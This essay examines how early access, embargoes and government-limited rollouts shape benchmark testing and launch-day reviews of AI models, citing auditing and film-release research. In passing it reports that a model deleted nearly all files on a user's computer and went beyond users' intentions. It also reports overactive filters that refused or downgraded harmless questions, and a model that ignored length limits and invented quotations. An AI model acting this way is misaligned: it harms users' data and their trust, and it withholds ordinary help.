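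Anthropic followed in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check the data for misuse and send any warnings to the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the change came after businesses complained. A small nonprofit such as ARC Prize would have had much less influence by itself.

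Either system could help a benchmark organisation that qualified as a customer. With Anthropic's system, ARC Prize could keep control of the stored copy of its questions but would have to trust the software that scans them.

Testers can also limit the damage from a leak by replacing their questions. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year. It also compares models' scores on public and private tasks, because a narrowing gap may mean that the private ones have leaked. But good questions take a lot of work to replace. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize had between two and ten people try each task and kept only the tasks that at least two people solved.

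A simpler remedy would be for developers to exempt named testers from data retention during an agreed test. Monitoring is most useful against customers who hide what they are doing, but the developer would know who the tester was and roughly how many requests to expect. Someone who stole the tester's password could still misuse the account, but a spending limit would restrict the damage. ARC Prize already caps each run at $10,000.

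## How early access affects the timing and tone of public reviews

People can't tell from a benchmark score whether they would enjoy working with a model, so many also look for a review by someone who has used it. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical users, and found that 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. On launch day, the most detailed reviews tend to come from people the developer gave early access to. The developer therefore influences who writes first, and may influence how favourable their reviews are.

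### Embargoes and the first reviews

An embargo removes the advantage of rushing, so an early reviewer can spend a week on the model and still be among the first to publish. Without one, reviewers would race one another, and whoever published after an hour's use might get most of the readers. The embargo also gives the developer a batch of detailed reviews on the day when public interest is highest.

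Every, a company that publishes newsletters and makes AI software, tested Claude Fable 5.1 for about a week before publishing what it called a day-zero review. Its staff ran 12 consulting tasks and a set of writing tests, had the model rebuild the company's document editor from a single prompt, and compared it with Claude Opus 5 in their Slack assistant. A reviewer who started on launch morning couldn't have finished all of that the same day.

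Willison had no early access to Fable 5 when Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026. He published *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* around that evening, after about five and a half hours of use. He had used the model for real work, including a new feature that lets his software pause and ask the user for approval. He learned a lot in a day, but from a narrow sample, since nearly all of his $110 worth of usage came from one session.

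By contrast, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, had early access and described a project on which Fable 5 worked for nine and a half hours, longer than all of Willison's testing. As models take on longer jobs, people who start testing on launch day will find it harder to review those jobs until the next day or the next week.

Other writers publish much later. The novelist Robin Sloan praised the model in *Fable is very good* (2026) on 6 July, almost a month after the launch. Mowshowitz, who usually collects other people's reactions before giving his own verdict, published *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* after the model had gone offline, but wrote it as if readers could still use it. Late reviewers can draw on more experience, but many readers will have chosen a model by then.

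An embargo stops reviewers from comparing notes in public, so several of them may make the same mistake, and nobody outside can correct it until the launch. The developer also decides how long early access lasts. A month under embargo gives reviewers time to find faults, while two days mostly gives the developer publicity.

### What a first-day review can't know

Reviewers with early access sometimes finish writing before they know a model's price, so they can judge whether it is good but not whether it is worth buying. Every noted that Anthropic hadn't given it a price for Fable 5.1 when it filed its review, although the published page also lists prices, presumably added at the last minute. One of its testers, Mike Taylor, was withholding the top rating until more people could afford work of this quality.

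A few testers can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a model deletes files it shouldn't in one session out of 5,000. Five reviewers who each run 100 sessions would together have only about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. A million sessions after launch would produce about 200 cases.

Early praise may have missed a problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI made generally available on 9 July 2026. The investor Matt Shumer tried it before then and called it an amazing model, though he preferred Fable for almost every task. After the release, he reported that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Mowshowitz quotes Shumer and another user with a similar complaint, and says he doesn't know how common the problem is. OpenAI had noted in the model card that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, so careful readers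 had some warning that the early praise didn't give.

The product may also change once the reviews are out. For its first few days, Sol reasoned for longer than its settings indicated. OpenAI, which described this as part of an experiment, then reversed it. Anyone who tested Sol in those days, with or without early access, judged a slightly different product from the one people used afterwards.

Fable 5 changed more drastically. In June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic cut off foreign users, and Anthropic took the model offline. It was back by early July. A reader who followed a launch-day recommendation to move their work to Fable 5 would have had to move it back within weeks.

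The engineer Addy Osmani found that Fable's filters sent harmless questions to a weaker model, including "What is a cell?" and one about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish. He suspected that Anthropic had made the filters more sensitive to get through the export-control review quickly. If he was right, launch-day reviewers couldn't have described the filters that users encountered later, though Mollick did complain at launch that the security filters interrupted him "way too often".

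### How the government changed the order for GPT-5.6

A developer doesn't always decide who gets a model first. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, before the framework existed, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

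OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and gave it to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI said it didn't want this process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users and developers.

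The restriction affected reviewers as well as customers. Every's staff had been using Sol for about a month when they lost access at the end of June. Katie Parrott (2026) published their review in *Vibe Check* on 8 July, a day before the public could use the model. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot company T3 Chat, also lost access for a time and joked that he "quickly started to go insane without it".

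For 13 days, the public had an official announcement, OpenAI's test results and a growing number of enthusiastic posts, but most people couldn't check any of it. On 8 July, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that many of the most enthusiastic reviews had come from OpenAI's own employees and that independent review was limited. Unlike an ordinary embargo, which keeps early users quiet until everyone else can try the model, this arrangement let them talk about it first.

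The government gave security as its reason, and nothing suggests that it chose the companies for their opinions. Its choice still affected public discussion, because critics without access had to wait. Willison, for instance, published his post on the new models the morning they became generally available.

The gap may have made some of the praise warmer, too. Parrott's colleagues compared going back to older models with returning to the Stone Age and with shooting a basketball twice the normal weight. Losing a tool is a fairly good way to find out how much you relied on it, so the warmer praise isn't necessarily biased. But reviewers who have just got the tool back may pay less attention to its faults.

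### Ways that access could change the tone

Suppose the people with early access do write kinder reviews. There are several possible reasons, and some of them don't involve any dishonesty.

The developer may invite people who were already going to like the model, which would give readers too good an impression even if every review were sincere. Suppose 40 honest reviewers would give a new model an average score of 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the developer could predict their scores perfectly and invited the ten most favourable, the published average would be about 7.9. If it could predict the scores only loosely from past reviews, with a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual scores, the average would still be about 6.9.

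A developer can get favourable early reviews without choosing enthusiasts, by choosing people whose work suits the model. In an experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, language models judged answers to coding problems from the point of view of invented users, such as a beginner or a researcher. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit each user, GPT-5.1's win rate against a smaller OpenAI model rose from 3% to 77% for the beginner and fell from 91% to 58% for the advanced user. Because software played the users, the experiment shows only that the task and the judge's needs can reverse a verdict, but a developer that selects its reviewers is also selecting their tasks and needs.

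Gratitude for early access could affect a review even if the reviewer never expected another invitation. Being one of the few people to see something new is exciting, and some of that excitement may show in the review. The hope of future access is a more calculated motive. Writers whose readers expect a review on launch day know it would be harder to publish one on time if the developer stopped inviting them, even if the developer never threatens to.

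Payment and events add to both pressures. A reviewer who has met the engineers and appeared in the company's video may find it more awkward to call the product mediocre. They may also feel obliged to defend an opinion that the company has already shown to thousands of people.

Finally, the early model may really have been better than the released one, or at least different. In that case, the reviewer accurately described a model the public never received.

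Disclosure helps with some of these problems more than others. Readers can discount a review when they learn that the company paid the reviewer or flew them to an event, but they can't easily allow for the sceptics whom the company never invited. Reviewers also can't disclose that the model will change if they don't know it will.

### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5

The best-documented example is an event that OpenAI held at its headquarters a couple of weeks before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI invited five developers: Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang and Willison. Willison says he had to sign an NDA and a waiver allowing OpenAI to use video of him. The developers were paid to spend a couple of hours experimenting with the new models while a professional crew filmed them, and OpenAI put the video on YouTube.

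This event combined nearly everything that might make a reviewer kinder: a very small invited group, money, a visit to the company and a part in its publicity. Willison disclosed all of it on his blog, which is more than most reviewers do. In his launch-day review, he called GPT-5 "my new favorite model", but his praise was fairly measured. He also wrote that it wasn't a dramatic departure from earlier models and was only occasionally impressive.

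Browne was more enthusiastic. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a post on a technology blog, he loved GPT-5, but many users hated it once they could try it, and people then called him a shill. The post reports that in a follow-up video, Browne said the public version differed from the one he had tested and that being at the event hadn't affected his opinion.

The blogger didn't quite believe that last part. He thought Browne was sincere, but that liking the model, getting it early and appearing in the marketing would all have reinforced one another. He admitted to the same weakness, having been much more excited recording a podcast at an Apple conference than he would have been on an ordinary call. His intuition is sensible, but we can't judge the size of the effect from one person's memory of a podcast.

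Browne's explanation has quite a lot of support. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models with a router, a program that chose which model would answer each question. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed it was a single model and blamed the router for the poor results. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, wrote that the router was broken at first, that OpenAI had temporarily imposed severe limits on use, and that both the limits and the router changed rapidly after release. It was often unclear which model people were complaining about.

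Two other early users' remarks support this. Mollick had called GPT-5 "a very big deal", but two days after the launch he wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that people who asked it a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. Hylak, who had been at the preview, thought GPT-5 was fantastic in the right software but that ChatGPT was "really bad right now". He said he had no idea how OpenAI had let this happen.

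Hylak accepted the same invitation as Browne but still criticised ChatGPT, which he probably wouldn't have done if the money and the cameras had been enough to secure his loyalty. His remarks fit the view that the early testers had seen a good model and the public got a confusing product built around it. The event may still have affected the testers' tone, since Hylak praised the model itself, and nobody knows what the five would have written if they had first used GPT-5 through the public router.

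OpenAI could have avoided some of the trouble by letting reviewers use ChatGPT as it would be on launch day, with the same limits and router. Otherwise, reviewers could state which version they had used and promise to repeat a few of their tests on the public version.

### Reviews of Fable and Sol in 2026

Later reviews give a few chances to compare people with and without early access. They also show how much the disclosures vary.

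| Review | Access before launch | What the reviewer disclosed | Praise | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison on GPT-5 | Yes | NDA, video waiver, paid time and filming | His new favourite model | Not a dramatic departure |
| Willison on Fable 5 | No | About 5.5 hours of use, on his own $100-a-month plan | "Something of a beast" | Slow and expensive |
| Mollick on Fable 5 | Yes | That he had early access | A very real leap over every model he had used | Overactive filters, high cost, odd prose |
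| Every on Fable 5.1 | Yes, about a week | That Anthropic gave it access and had no input on the review | The strongest coding model it had used | Ignores limits, invents quotations |

Mollick and Willison were both very impressed by Fable 5, and both complained about its cost. Mollick was the one with early access, but he was, if anything, harsher about the filters. He also worried that the model made hundreds of small decisions he couldn't see, a criticism that a reviewer needs some long projects to form.

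Two writers are too few to settle the matter. Fable 5 may have been so good that nearly everyone praised it, which would hide a small bias. A mediocre model would be a better test, because reviewers would have more room to be generous.

Willison liked GPT-5 with early access and Fable 5 without it, so early access can't be the only reason for his enthusiasm. But the models came out ten months apart, and both may have deserved the praise.

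Every's review of Fable 5.1 shows that a warm verdict can contain specific criticism. The model wrote 1,288 words when asked for 1,000, and produced 43 quotations from a set of sources when asked for 8 to 12. On one task, five of the 27 quotations that Every could check weren't in the source. Such precise criticism could help both the developer and readers considering the model for research. Every also separated Anthropic's claims from its own findings, saying, for example, that it hadn't run the safety tests or measured the savings against Fable 5.

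The publication Every had been unimpressed by Anthropic's two previous releases, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. It summarised one of its reviews by saying that there was a cheaper, faster or smarter alternative for any use of the model. Anthropic still gave Every early access to Fable 5.1. This is modest evidence that an unenthusiastic review doesn't end a reviewer's access, at least when the reviewer has a large audience and usually likes AI products. Writers with smaller audiences may be more likely to lose access if they offend a developer.

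OpenAI also seems to have been tolerant. Browne explained publicly that the released GPT-5 differed from the one he had tested, which OpenAI can't have welcomed, yet he was an early tester of GPT-5.6 less than a year later. Before its general release, he called Sol a world leader at using a computer. Nothing in the record rules out the possibility that OpenAI kept him because he was usually enthusiastic.

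Some early users of Sol preferred competing models, and Shumer said so publicly the day before the launch. Parrott's review gave Sol 56 out of 100 on Every's test of senior engineering work, compared with 90 for Fable, and ranked it last of six models on the writing benchmark.

Yet in the headline, Every called Sol its favourite model to collaborate with, and in the text it argued that the score of 56 undersold the model. A good explanation is that Every's staff found Sol quick to respond to corrections, which matters in daily work but not in a test where the model works alone. But a reviewer who wanted to be kind could have given the same explanation. Readers who can see both the score and the verdict can decide for themselves, so reviewers should publish results that don't fit their conclusion, as Every did.

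Reviewers still vary in how much they disclose about early access. Every's two-sentence statement covers who provided the model and who controlled the text. Mollick tells readers that he had access but gives no terms. Lenny's Newsletter's *Claude Fable 5 review* also announces early access, alongside a promise to cover what the model gets "very wrong". In only a few more lines, a reviewer could state how long they had the model, which version it was, whether the developer paid for anything or saw the text in advance, and what they had agreed not to discuss. Readers can't assume that commentators' agreements have the same terms as safety evaluators' contracts.

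### Two measured parallels

No published study appears to have measured whether early access changes the tone of AI reviews. The closest good evidence comes from pollution audits and films.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a randomised trial in 2013 on auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private firms to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's regulator and left about half of the 473 plants in the trial under this system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

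Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests they were writing down whatever number would pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

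This is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its own inspector can corrupt the inspection. It applies best to outside evaluators who depend on developers for contracts, and less well to writers such as Mollick and Willison, who answer to readers as well as developers. Thousands of those readers can try the model within hours and complain, as Browne discovered, whereas people living near a factory can't easily measure its particulates.

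The trial also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central payment or the repeated measurements. Fear of a second measurement may explain most of it. If so, AI reviews already have some of the remedy, because the public repeats reviewers' tests after every launch. But a judgement like "it feels smart" is harder to check than an air pollution reading, so a reviewer can be too generous without anyone being able to prove it.

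A developer can also give critics no early access. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied a similar choice by film studios in a 2012 paper covering 1,303 widely released films. Studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes withhold it until then, which the trade calls a cold opening. If audiences reasoned as in the disclosure models of Grossman and Milgrom, they would assume that a withheld film was bad, and the studio would gain nothing by withholding it.

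The researchers compared films of similar quality, judged partly by critics' eventual reviews. The cold-opened films earned about 20% to 30% more at the American box office than films that critics had seen in advance, but they also tended to disappoint fans. Apparently many people didn't notice the missing reviews or didn't infer that the film was probably bad.

Unlike the pollution trial, this study wasn't randomised. Studios chose which films to withhold and may have picked ones whose fans would have come anyway. The researchers adjusted for budgets and other known differences, but they couldn't adjust for everything the studios knew.

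If AI users are as inattentive as filmgoers, a developer with a disappointing model could gain by giving no one early access. I expect the gain to be smaller than for films. A cinema keeps the ticket money even if the viewer dislikes the film, but a business customer can test a model on its own work and go back to the old one. A film also earns much of its money in its first weeks, while developers depend on people who keep using a model for months. Withholding early access could still affect news coverage, which is concentrated in the first few days.

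The study concerns the absence of reviews, so we can't tell from it whether critics become kinder when a studio invites them. Duflo and colleagues' trial concerns reports that may be false. Neither measures gratitude or the excitement of seeing something first.

### The case for longer use

Blaming early access for favourable reviews may also be a mistake, because people who have used a model for longer may know more about it, and what they have learned may be good.

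Sean Goedecke argues in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that nobody can judge a new model at launch. Benchmarks overstate how good models are because developers try hard to do well on them. Informal tests, such as asking a favourite question or requesting a drawing of a pelican, reveal less as models improve. The only reliable method is to give the model one's own difficult work and check the answers, which is slow because the person checking must also understand the problem.

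His main example is GPT-5. The mood at launch was very negative, but three months later he considered it a very strong model for multi-step work with tools, and its derivative GPT-5-Codex had become his favourite for coding. Mowshowitz had suspected something similar within days, arguing in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that OpenAI had botched the release so badly that people were underrating the models.

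If they were right, the early reviewers of GPT-5 were more accurate than the people who called Browne a shill. This doesn't fully vindicate his review, because ordinary users used GPT-5 through the router and he hadn't. Goedecke is also only one programmer, and his view is based partly on a version specialised for coding. Still, a gap between early reviewers and the public isn't enough to show that the early reviewers were biased.

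Longer use doesn't always make people's opinions of a model more favourable. Every's head of operations, Arielle Shipper, found Sol magical at first, but late in the testing she caught it making a serious calculation error, which shook her trust in it. A shorter test would have left her with a higher opinion of the model. The extra time revealed a weakness in Sol and seems to have revealed strengths in GPT-5, but the later opinion was better informed in both cases.

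Tone is a poor measure of a reviewer's independence. A friendly review by someone who has spent a month using the model for difficult work may deserve more trust than a scathing one written after brief use. More useful tests are whether the review identifies faults that other people can reproduce and whether its judgement still looks right three months later.

### A comparison that would separate the two effects

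If a developer agreed to take part, an experiment could distinguish biased reviewers from well-informed ones. The organisers would recruit qualified reviewers, including some known sceptics, and assign them to three groups by lottery so that the developer couldn't pick friendly reviewers.

- The invited group would get the model from the developer two weeks before launch, on the usual terms, with no promise of access to the next one.
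- The protected group would get the same model for the same two weeks, but from an independent body such as a university. That body would guarantee them access to the next three models whatever they wrote.
- The launch-day group would start when the public did. They would publish a review that evening and another after two weeks of use.

All the reviewers would test the same frozen version and record their hours. Readers who didn't know which group a reviewer was in would then score each review for tone. Engineers would try to reproduce the faults the reviews described and judge how serious they were.

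If the invited group wrote kinder reviews than the protected group, the likely cause would be their dependence on the developer, because both groups had the same time with the same model. If the launch-day group found many more real faults in their second review than in their first, longer use would be improving their criticism, and both effects could easily be present. Any remaining difference between the protected group's reviews and the launch-day group's second reviews would suggest that seeing the model first also affects reviews.

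Suppose, as a rough guide, that tone scores out of 10 have a standard deviation of 1.5. Such a study would then need about 36 reviewers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 142 in each. OpenAI's preview had five people, so even with a comparison group of the same size, it could have revealed only a very large effect.

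Running the experiment over several launches would let the organisers put each reviewer in a different group each time and compare that person's reviews with one another. It would also reduce the risk of drawing conclusions from one unusually good or bad model.

An easier study could use existing reviews. Researchers could collect every launch review by people who, like Willison, sometimes get early access and sometimes don't, and compare each person's reviews with and without it. They could also compare reviewers' headlines with their own test results. If reviewers with early access wrote warmer headlines than others did for the same scores, that would suggest they were being kind rather than drawing on better knowledge of the model.

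The weakness of this cheaper study is that developers decide when to offer access. If they share strong models early and hold back weak ones, as studios do with bad films, reviews written with early access will be kinder even if access doesn't affect reviewers' judgement. Comparing several reviewers of the same model on the same day would remove most of that problem, but developers would still choose whom to invite.
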